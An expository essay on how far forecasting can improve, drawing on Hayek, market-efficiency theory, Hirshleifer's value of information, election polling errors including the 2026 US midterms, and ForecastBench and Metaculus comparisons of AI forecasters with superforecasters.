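In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it concerns particular places and moments, and no one has more than a fraction of it. The newsletter essay *Context Engineering* gives the example of a factory foreman who knows which machine is about to fail but could not put that knowledge into a report. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices coordinate them.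 If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users everywhere use less, although few of them know why.

The argument also applies to forecasting, because the best possible probabilities depend on what information a predictor can obtain. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation, because it can record local knowledge that people could not previously pass on and lets whoever is in charge process far more of it. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and finds early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb's published discussion, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts centralisation as a possibility. *Context Engineering* maintains that Hayek's problem survives.

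The foreman supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, since a microphone and a record of past breakdowns might capture most of what he hears. Other knowledge is harder to collect. A seller who is asking for 100 but would accept 80 has a reason not to tell a system that also advises buyers. A shopper may not know what she would pay for a new product until she sees it, so there is nothing to record before then. A system could estimate both from past behaviour, often quite well, but only as probabilities. Better information inside a firm also does not show that anyone could forecast a whole economy, where competing firms have reasons to hide their plans from each other.

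### Why prices move only on news

Markets already gather some of this scattered knowledge, because people can profit by trading on what they know. National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value* describes a February 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper on markets where people bet on economic figures. These markets predicted consumer price inflation with significantly smaller errors than the economists in Bloomberg's survey. On the eve of every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the decision with the highest market odds was the one the Fed made.

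Suppose that a share will be worth 100 if a drug wins approval and nothing if it fails, and that the chance of approval, given everything anyone knows, is 60%. Leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk, the share should cost 60. The price will then rise by 40 with probability 0.6 or fall by 60 with probability 0.4, so the expected change is

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0

The same holds for any price that equals the expected value given all available information. If traders could foresee a rise, they would buy now, and the price would rise immediately. Only information that nobody could have predicted can move the price. Zhao and colleagues weighted indicators by the reaction to surprises because share prices already reflect the part of a figure that economists expect.

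The better a market uses information, the harder its changes are to predict. A trader who can't beat the market has shown only that the price already reflects what she knows, not that the future is unknowable. Suppose a company's share will be worth 100 if its drug wins approval. If everyone learned tonight that the drug would be approved, the price would jump to 100 and stay there. If everyone were certain about everything, nobody could profit from a forecast, because every price would already have adjusted.

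### Who pays for the information

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that market prices cannot reflect all available information if that information costs anything to obtain. When traders investigate a company, their trades move its share price to reflect what they have learned. If the price revealed everything, anyone could learn the same for free, and nobody would pay to investigate. But if nobody investigated, the price would reveal nothing, and investigating would become very profitable.

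Traders can profit from investigating if prices reveal some of the information but not all of it. Other trades, such as those of people who need cash, hide part of what the informed traders know. Suppose that an investigation costs 20 and earns 100 if no one else has made one, and that the earnings fall steadily to zero as the share of informed traders, s, rises to 1. Traders keep investigating until 100(1 − s) = 20, which happens when 80% of them are informed. If AI cut the cost to 1, the share would rise to 99%. Prices would be more accurate, but enough information would remain unrevealed for the last investigator to recover the cost.

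A system that gave away perfect forecasts would avoid the paradox, because traders would not have to pay for them. Someone would still have to pay for the observations used to make the forecasts, though governments already do this for official statistics.

A free system could also discourage people from learning for themselves. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of work by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, explains that people who study their own problems also add to general knowledge that others can use. If they rely on AI instead, that general knowledge may shrink, and in the extreme case it gradually disappears. This theoretical result depends on AI not replacing the knowledge that people stop producing.

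### When a perfect forecast makes people worse off

Better forecasts can enrich the people who have them without benefiting anyone else. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community in which each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out in only one case. If one person secretly learns which case will occur, she can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy more of those that will pay out. She ends up with 333 units in a good year or 200 in a bad one, at her neighbours' expense. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and each person still has 200 or 80.

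Public forecasts become valuable when people can act on them by producing something different. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can also make a small investment that yields 2.5 extra units of corn, but she must choose in advance whether it pays off in a good year or in a bad one. A claim to a unit of corn costs 0.3 for a good year and 0.5 for a bad one, so the investment is worth 0.75 if it pays off in a good year and 1.25 if it pays off in a bad one, and everyone chooses the bad year. A public forecast of a good year would make everyone switch. A person who learns it secretly has no reason to switch, because she can sell her 2.5 worthless claims for 1.25 and buy more good-year corn than switching would have produced. (Her incentive to trade on her secret may be familiar to forecasting companies. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder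 who says that hedge funds are normally his quickest buyers.)

Hirshleifer's most surprising result is that a perfect public forecast can leave everyone worse off in advance. Suppose that two farmers each have an even chance of harvesting 100 or nothing, and that exactly one of them will succeed. Each values a harvest at its square root, which means that the first few units matter more than the last few. If they agree to share, each is sure of 50, with a utility of √50, or 7.07. Now suppose that a perfect forecaster announces who will succeed before they sign. The lucky farmer has no reason to share, so one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is therefore

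½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

The forecast has removed the farmers' insurance without changing the total harvest of 100. A guaranteed harvest of 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as much as half of her guaranteed 50 to delay the forecast until they had signed.

An imperfect forecast does less damage than a perfect one. Suppose the farmers can still trade at fair odds after hearing it. A farmer with a 70% chance of success can then exchange her uncertain harvest for a guaranteed 70. Before the forecast, neither farmer knows which of them it will favour.

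| Chance given to the favoured farmer | Guaranteed shares after trading | Expected utility before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 and 50 | 7.07 |
| 70% | 70 and 30 | 6.92 |
| 90% | 90 and 10 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 100 and 0 | 5.00 |

The loss is small for a modestly informative forecast and grows quickly as the forecast approaches certainty.

The result depends on the farmers being unable to act on the warning. If the unlucky farmer could plant a hardier crop and save more than about 17 units, the forecast would be worth having even without a contract, since ½ × (√100 + √17.2) is about 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off for a whole economy, where public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another. When insurance is the better protection, even free and accurate public information can be harmful.

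If the farmers sign insurance contracts before they hear the forecast, they keep their insurance and can still replant. But a system that issued accurate forecasts years ahead might leave no time to sign first. People could not buy ordinary insurance against an illness that everyone already knew they would get, although a compulsory scheme could still share the cost.

Such a scheme would have to work without the farmers' voluntary agreement. They could reach one before the forecast, when both want to share, but afterwards they disagree about sharing because both know which of them will harvest nothing.

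## Elections

Voters, like traders and depositors, can read forecasts and react to them. But election forecasts are easier to check than economic ones, because an election has a fixed date, an official count and only a few possible winners. Pollsters can also ask people how they plan to vote.

### From a lead to a probability

Suppose that polls put a candidate one point ahead. To turn this into a chance of winning, a forecaster needs to know how far such estimates usually miss. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

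chance of winning = Φ(expected lead / error of the lead)

Suppose a candidate leads by 1 point and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate's chance of winning is Φ(0.25), or 60%, where Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. If better information cuts the standard deviation to 1 point, the chance becomes Φ(1), or 84%.

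| Expected lead | Error of 4 points | Error of 2 points | Error of 1 point | Error of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 51% | 52% | 54% | 84% |
| 1 point | 60% | 69% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 4 points | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The outcome of a near tie remains uncertain until the forecast error is about as small as the lead. Across many races, though, reducing the error steadily improves forecasts. Suppose the leads in a large set of races vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A well-calibrated forecaster with a 4-point error then has an expected Brier score of 0.091. The score falls to 0.045 with a 2-point error and to 0.023 with a 1-point error. Each halving of the error roughly halves the score because about half as many races remain in doubt.

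Forecasters also use background conditions, which political scientists call fundamentals: the state of the economy, the president's popularity and which party holds office. Suppose the polls give a 2-point lead with an error of 4 points, and the fundamentals give a 6-point lead with an error of 6. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared error. The combined lead is 3.2 points with an error of 3.3, and the chance of winning rises from 69% on the polls alone to 83%.

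### Errors that polls share

A poll of 800 people usually has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and the true figure should fall within that range 95% of the time. The margin covers only the error that comes from choosing respondents at random. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level contests with the results. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins imply. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls but only 73% of Senate polls. In a two-candidate race, the error in the lead is twice the error in either candidate's share, because overstating one share understates the other by the same amount.

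Late changes of mind don't explain much of this error, since polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that the error shared by all polls of a contest averaged about 2 percentage points in Senate and governor's races and about 1 point in presidential races. Different pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so unexpected turnout affects all their polls.

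Suppose that each poll has a shared error of 2 points and a separate error of 2.9 points, which together make 3.5. The typical error of an average of n polls is then

√(2² + 2.9²/n)

The error in a candidate's vote share is 2.2 points with ten polls and 2.02 with a hundred. Even a million polls would leave an error of 2 points in the share, or 4 points in the lead. With an error that large, a candidate who is one point ahead has a 60% chance of winning, as in the earlier example.

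Forecasters can't subtract the shared error, because its direction changes. From 1998 to 2014 the polls favoured neither party overall, as one would expect if pollsters correct any lasting bias they notice.

Shared errors also matter when a candidate needs several states. If she needs three states and has a 20% chance in each, her chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the errors are independent and 20% if one error moves all three states together. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on the morning of that election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99%. Forecasters who read the same polls can differ this much if they make different assumptions about how errors in different states move together.

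### What the campaign does not change

Many elections are more predictable than their polls suggest. In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, Gelman and King (1993) asked why polls swung wildly during the campaign when political scientists could predict the popular vote to within a few percentage points months in advance. In a later chapter, *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, they note that Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one stage in 1988 and lost by 8.

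Their explanation is that early polls reflect whatever information people have at the start. As Johnston and Lachance summarise it, the campaign then clarifies the choice, and voters move towards the candidate one would expect from their party loyalties, ideology, social groups and the economy. In the summer of 1988, someone who understood these forces could have predicted voters' choices better than the voters themselves.

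Gelman and King make an exception for very close elections. Suppose that fundamentals predict a candidate's share of the vote with an error of 3 points, and therefore the lead with an error of 6 points. If the forecast is 55 to 45, the favourite has a 95% chance of winning. If it is 50 to 50, each candidate has an even chance. In 2000 most academic models predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote comfortably. He won it by about half a point, and the presidency depended on the result in a single state.

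### 537 votes in Florida

George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes out of more than 5.8 million cast for the two main candidates. In *The Butterfly Did It*, Wand, Shotts and colleagues attributed more than that many mistaken votes to the layout of Palm Beach County's ballot. The ballot listed the candidates in two columns, with a single column of punch holes between them. Gore was second in the left-hand column, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a conservative candidate at the top of the right-hand column. The official who designed the ballot had reportedly split the names over two pages to make the type larger.

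Wand and colleagues conclude that at least 2,000 Democratic voters chose Buchanan by mistake. His share of the county's election-day vote was four times his share of its absentee vote, which was cast on ballots with a different layout. No other Florida county showed a significant difference of this kind. The excess votes also came mainly from strongly Democratic precincts and from people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate. Buchanan had few other supporters in the county, so it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of this evidence.

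Bush's lead in Florida in 2000 was 537 votes, about 0.009% of the two candidates' combined vote. A forecaster whose best estimate matched that lead exactly, with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, would have given him a 54% chance of winning. To give him even an 84% chance, she would have needed a standard error of about 537 votes out of nearly six million.

She could have learned about the ballot in advance, because the county had to settle the layout before election day. Suppose she had tested it on 1,000 volunteers who behaved just like the county's voters. About one voter in 200 made the mistake, so she would have seen around five errors, give or take two. Across the whole county, that uncertainty amounts to roughly 900 votes, which is more than Bush's margin. She would also have needed similar precision about turnout and spoiled ballots in every other county, and about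 a legal fight over recounts that ended in the US Supreme Court.

Most of this uncertainty could in principle have been reduced, since it need not involve any quantum event. But the information was scattered among millions of people, some of whom had not yet decided whether to vote. Florida is an extreme case. In most years, a forecaster with an error of one percentage point would get nearly every state right, though she would be least reliable in close contests, where people most want a forecast.

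### When voters read the odds

A lead of 52 to 48 with a 4-point error in the lead is the same forecast as an 84% chance of winning, but the percentage sounds like a landslide. *Projecting confidence*, a post about research by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, describes an experiment in which people saw one of these two types of forecast for a hypothetical race. Those who saw the chance of winning were much more certain who would win than those who saw the expected vote share and its margin of error.

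This certainty may keep people at home. In *Projecting Confidence* (2021), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes report from their experiments that such forecasts confuse many people and lower turnout. Part of the evidence comes from an economic game in which players voted less when the stated chance of winning was very high or very low, according to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*. The game leaves out many reasons people vote in real elections, such as habit and a sense of duty, so the real effect could be smaller. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers accept that they cannot say whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

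If a confident forecast discourages both sides equally from voting, the lead doesn't change. Suppose it mainly discourages the favourite's supporters, and that publishing her chance of winning as p reduces her lead by 4(p − 0.5) points. If she would otherwise lead by 4 points, with a standard error of 4 points, her chance would be 84%, but announcing that figure would shrink her lead to about 2.6 points and her chance to 74%. Simon's theorem guarantees that in a case like this some forecast stays correct after it is published, and here it is about 77%. But existing experiments don't measure voters' response well enough for a forecaster to find that figure in a real election.

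### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, and most final forecasts had favoured them in both. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) gives the final odds from several statistical models and from the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026) adds a polling company's odds.

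| Forecaster or market | Chance of a Democratic House | Chance of a Democratic Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99% | 67% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

The polls beneath these odds were less accurate than usual. They gave the Democrats a lead of about 9 points in the national House vote, and the party won by nearly 14. In the 27 races for governor and the Senate that Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) examines, the polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by 8 to 9 points in the Senate races in Texas, Georgia and North Carolina. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, puts the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998. (These are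 errors in the lead, so they are not directly comparable with the errors in vote share from the earlier study.)

Polling errors again went in the same direction across races. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) compares polling averages with provisional results in 12 contested Senate races, and the Democrat did better than the polls in every one. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 12 going the same way would have been 1 in 2,048.

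Campbell (2026), in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief*, is kinder to the polls and says they largely succeeded, because they pointed to Democratic gains. They did succeed, but partly because the error happened to favour the Democrats, who were already ahead. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, cites two models in which the Democrats needed a national lead of about 4 points to win half the House seats. Had the polls missed by the same amount in the other direction, the Democrats' lead would have been just over 4 points and the House close to a toss-up. Such a miss would not have been unusual. In 2020 the polls gave the Democrats a lead of about 7 points, and they won the House vote by 3.

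The formula for the chance of winning can also be used in reverse, to estimate how large an error each forecaster assumed. The polls gave the Democrats a lead of 8.8 points, 4.8 more than they needed. A 98% chance of winning then implies a typical error of about 2.3 points, and the 84% chance given by another forecaster, Decision Desk HQ, implies about 4.8. The actual error was 4.7 points. This is only a rough check, because real models use much more than the national polls, but it suggests that the 98% forecast, which had one of the best scores, may have been too confident.

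Morris attributes most of the polling error to turnout. He argues that pollsters reached a fair sample of the public but misjudged who would vote. In his own final poll, the turnout adjustment moved the sample about 3 points towards the Democrats, when it should have moved it about 6.5. Other pollsters relied on whether people had voted before, so they gave too little weight to new voters, who leaned heavily Democratic. In 25 cases, a pollster's figure for likely voters was more Republican than its figure for all registered voters. In those cases, the likely-voter figure missed by 4.4 points on average and the registered-voter figure by 2.6.

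Pew Research Center considers it too early to identify the causes of the error, since records of who actually voted take time to compile. If Morris is right, much of the error was reducible, because the pollsters' data already contained a nearly correct estimate. People who told his pollsters that they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15 points, close to the result. But nobody could be sure beforehand that this group would be a reliable guide. People tend to overstate how likely they are to vote, so pollsters began using voting records to correct for this, which usually helps.

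Market prices added little to what the polls already showed. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found that markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the campaign. The markets did better near the end, when the polls were becoming outdated. In South Carolina, where the Democrat won a Senate seat, both large markets gave the Republican about a 70% chance on election day, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026).

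Wheeler (2026) tested AI systems less formally in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. Two weeks before the election, he told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. Wheeler asked for definite answers instead of probabilities, so nobody can score the chatbots properly. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because ten systems that read the same polls will share the polls' errors.

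Researchers have tried to replace polls by having language models answer survey questions as particular kinds of voters would. In 2024 the political scientist James Bisbee and his colleagues reported that ChatGPT's average answers resembled those of real Americans, but that individual answers varied too little from person to person and changed when the researchers repeated the questions months later. Newer models may do better on both counts, but they would still have to predict who will vote. A model trained on data from earlier elections could easily repeat the mistake of the pollsters who relied on voting records.

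### Telling the forecasters apart

FiftyPlusOne's final House forecast had a Brier score of 0.0003, and Polymarket's scored 0.003. Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne and was grading his own work, acknowledges that small differences in method could have put any of these forecasters first. He also reports that his forecast beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August. Every day's forecast was scored against the same outcome, so once the Democrats had won, whichever forecaster had given them the higher chance on a given day scored better for that day.

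Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argued in a 2024 paper that it may take decades, and sometimes far longer, to learn which presidential forecaster is best. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the favourite's true chance is p in every election, that one forecaster announces p, and that her rival announces q. The rival's Brier score is worse by (q − p)² on average, but in any single election the difference varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to stand out from chance, at twice its standard error, the number of elections must be about

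n = 16p(1 − p)/(q − p)²

If p is 0.7 and the rival says 0.9, this comes to 84 elections, or 336 years. If she says 0.8, it takes more than 1,300 years.

Gross overconfidence takes fewer elections to detect. If a forecaster gives the favourite a 99% chance in each of five elections, and those odds are right, two or more upsets should happen only about once in a thousand times. If the favourite's true chance is 70%, two or more upsets are quite likely. A single upset is much weaker evidence. After Clinton's defeat, FiveThirtyEight scored 0.52 and the Princeton Election Consortium 0.98 (lower is better), but Princeton would have had the better score if she had won.

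Congressional elections offer hundreds of races at a time, but fewer independent tests. If the errors in 30 races have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the races provide about as much information about a forecaster's typical error as four or five independent races would. Most seats are also so safe that anyone can predict the winner, so a high share of correct predictions is unimpressive. Forecasters can learn more from each race by comparing the predicted margin with the actual one, which shows how far off they were even when they named the right winner. If researchers instead scored only the winners of presidential elections, they would need generations to test the prediction that AI will not beat trained humans at forecasting them, unless either the AI or the humans were much worse than the other.

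## How good forecasters are now, and whether there is a ceiling

Elections come too rarely to show who forecasts best, so researchers also compare forecasters on large sets of smaller questions. The best-known comparison of AI systems with skilled people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found in 2005 that experts' political forecasts were barely better than chance, and later coined the term "superforecaster".

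### Level with the superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half come from forecasting sites and betting markets, and many of these concern one-off events. Entrants give their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so an AI system can't have seen the answers in training.

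The Institute reports results on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher scores better. According to Harford, the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 in autumn 2026 and the typical superforecaster scored 68.9. The last column of the table gives approximate Brier scores, calculated by reversing the formula, which include the Institute's adjustment for question difficulty.

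| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.0973 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.0967 |
| Perfect certainty | 100 | 0 |

A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Harford concludes that people and machines are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

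The missing 31 points may not be room for improvement. Suppose that every event on the list had a true chance of either 89% or 11%, and that nobody could find out more. The best possible probabilities would then have a Brier score of 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098 and an index of 68.7, so the superforecasters and the best AI systems would already be at the ceiling. If most of the true chances were close to 0 or 1, these forecasters would be far below the ceiling. We can't tell from the index alone which case is true.

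(Kučinskas and colleagues also claim that the index rewards honesty just as the Brier score does. A reader's comment on their post disputes this, and the comment is right for a single question. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if she says so and 70 if she says 100%. Over hundreds of questions the temptation almost disappears, because luck then has little effect on the average Brier score.)

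AI systems caught up quickly. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.101. It cited a podcast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best people, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

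The Institute's test comparing Cassi with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

AI systems have also competed against people on the same questions. The forecasting site Metaculus holds a Cup each season, with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. The first AI system to win the Cup did so in September 2026, at the end of the summer season, and two others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winner that summer at 15%, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on his system and beat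 four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

A single Cup involves a lot of luck. Of the ten best human entrants in spring, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a machine that can update every forecast day and night. Not all of the best human forecasters enter. Metaculus also runs quarterly contests between AI systems and its own professional forecasters, and Good Judgment notes that the professionals had won all of them "by a large margin", though those results are older than the summer Cup.

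### A baseline from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made forecasts in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that they and the newest AI systems have not forecast any of the same questions. Comparing the two therefore depends on an adjustment for question difficulty. The Institute has said that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

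Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, says that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The company also objects to the questions. One "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer mostly from climate data.

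*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually easy mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006, so this worry seems minor. The sample size matters more. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so their Brier score on those questions is uncertain by about 0.017 either way. The Institute once estimated that AI systems take about a year to improve by that much. The human sample is therefore too small to date parity between AI systems and superforecasters on market questions to within a year.

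### Beating the price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters had these prices too. A system could score well by copying these prices, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the prices. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median looked better than the price, but luck could explain both results. About 90 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make about two of that many look better.

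But other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so he didn't pick them because they had done well. Judged separately, their results would be fairly strong evidence of real skill (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). On market questions, Cassi had an index of 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, while copying the market price would have scored 70.9. The Institute's own test models scored 68.1 when they had the price, which is worse than copying it, and 51.5 when they didn't.

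Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The Institute ties the scale to the average difficulty of all the market questions, and that average had risen. So even the distance from 100 depends partly on which questions the benchmark contains.

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system called AIA Forecaster that was less accurate than market prices by itself, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, measured this kind of contribution on 25 rounds of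 ForecastBench. Adding a standard model's forecast to the market price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by a factor of about 1.001 on average, compared with about 1.09 for superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecaster figure comes from a single round in 2024, so it could be well off. The models' contribution did not grow between 2024 and 2026, although systems that do their own research may have contributed slightly more.

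These results can be consistent with reports of large profits, because a trader can choose which questions to bet on. The Hindustan Times describes a developer at the forecasting company Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another company, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. Suppose that the price is exactly right in 95 markets out of 100 and wrong by 10 percentage points in the other five. A system that identifies those five can make money from them, but its average Brier score over all 100 is only 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005 better than the market's, far too small a difference for Dominus's test to detect. The $1.94 million is a poor guide to what AI forecasters usually earn, since it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and people seldom publicise their losses.

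### Questions that nobody can score yet

Most tests use questions about whether something will happen within a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, in which Alexander reports conversations with researchers at the Institute, lists several kinds of forecast that remain weak or untested. One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. The Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The researchers thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

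Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a voter what effect the winner would have. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being weak. A weak economy raises the opposition's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, and the chance of a crash the following year from 10% to 30%. Who wins has no effect on the chance of a crash. Crashes would still follow 21% of opposition victories and only 14% of government victories, because the opposition is more likely to win when the economy is weak. To learn whether electing the opposition would cause a crash, the voter needs a causal forecast, and no election can show whether that forecast was right, because only one side takes office.

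Long-range forecasts are difficult to test because it takes years to learn the outcome. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and it gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. The three forecasts are close, but they may share the same mistakes, and nobody can score them until 2040. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, though he has no rigorous test of this either.

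Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters underestimate progress in AI every year. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when the pace is changing. But one surprisingly fast period can make dozens of forecasts wrong together, so these misses are not independent and may count as little more than one large error.

### How much room is left

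In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit. The results so far show parity, which is consistent with their prediction. But they didn't specify how large an advantage would be meaningful, so the prediction would be hard to disprove.

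Most people certainly forecast well below the limit of what anyone can know. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. It is less clear how far the best human teams are from the limit. It would be a coincidence if human ability ended exactly there, and in chess, programs now play far better than any person. But if each improvement in forecasting is harder to achieve than the last, as in weather forecasting, good forecasters will tend to bunch together just below the limit, and the best teams could be close to it without any coincidence.

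Daniel Reeves offers evidence of this kind of bunching in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. In 2010 he, Sharad Goel and their colleagues compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models, using American football, baseball and the box office takings of films. The markets were only slightly better. Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather, and he expects AI systems to become slightly better than people but not much better. (He limits this to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different.)

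Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He gives the markets' advantage as 3% for sport and 6% for films, but thinks these percentages make the improvement look smaller than it was. In the sports data, knowing the teams' past results was 0.8 percentage points better than knowing only which team was at home, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as the past results had.

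The percentages refer to the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error. They can't settle the dispute because a 3% reduction is compatible with both a nearby ceiling and a distant one. Suppose a simple model's average squared error is 0.24. Reducing its typical error by 3% lowers this to 0.24 × 0.97² = 0.226, an improvement of 0.014. If 0.21 of the original error was irreducible, only 0.03 could ever be removed, and the market has removed nearly half of that. If only 0.10 was irreducible, 0.14 could be removed, and the market has removed a tenth of it.

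Alexander's best-known objection is that sports are designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest whose winner was obvious. Goel, Reeves and their colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the comparison using only football games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing record. In those games the market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used past results and 15.1 for a baseline that ignored them. The market's advantage was still small in these less even games, so the design of sports leagues explains less of the result than Alexander's objection requires. The objection is stronger against extending the result to politics, where nobody has arranged for the two sides to be equal.

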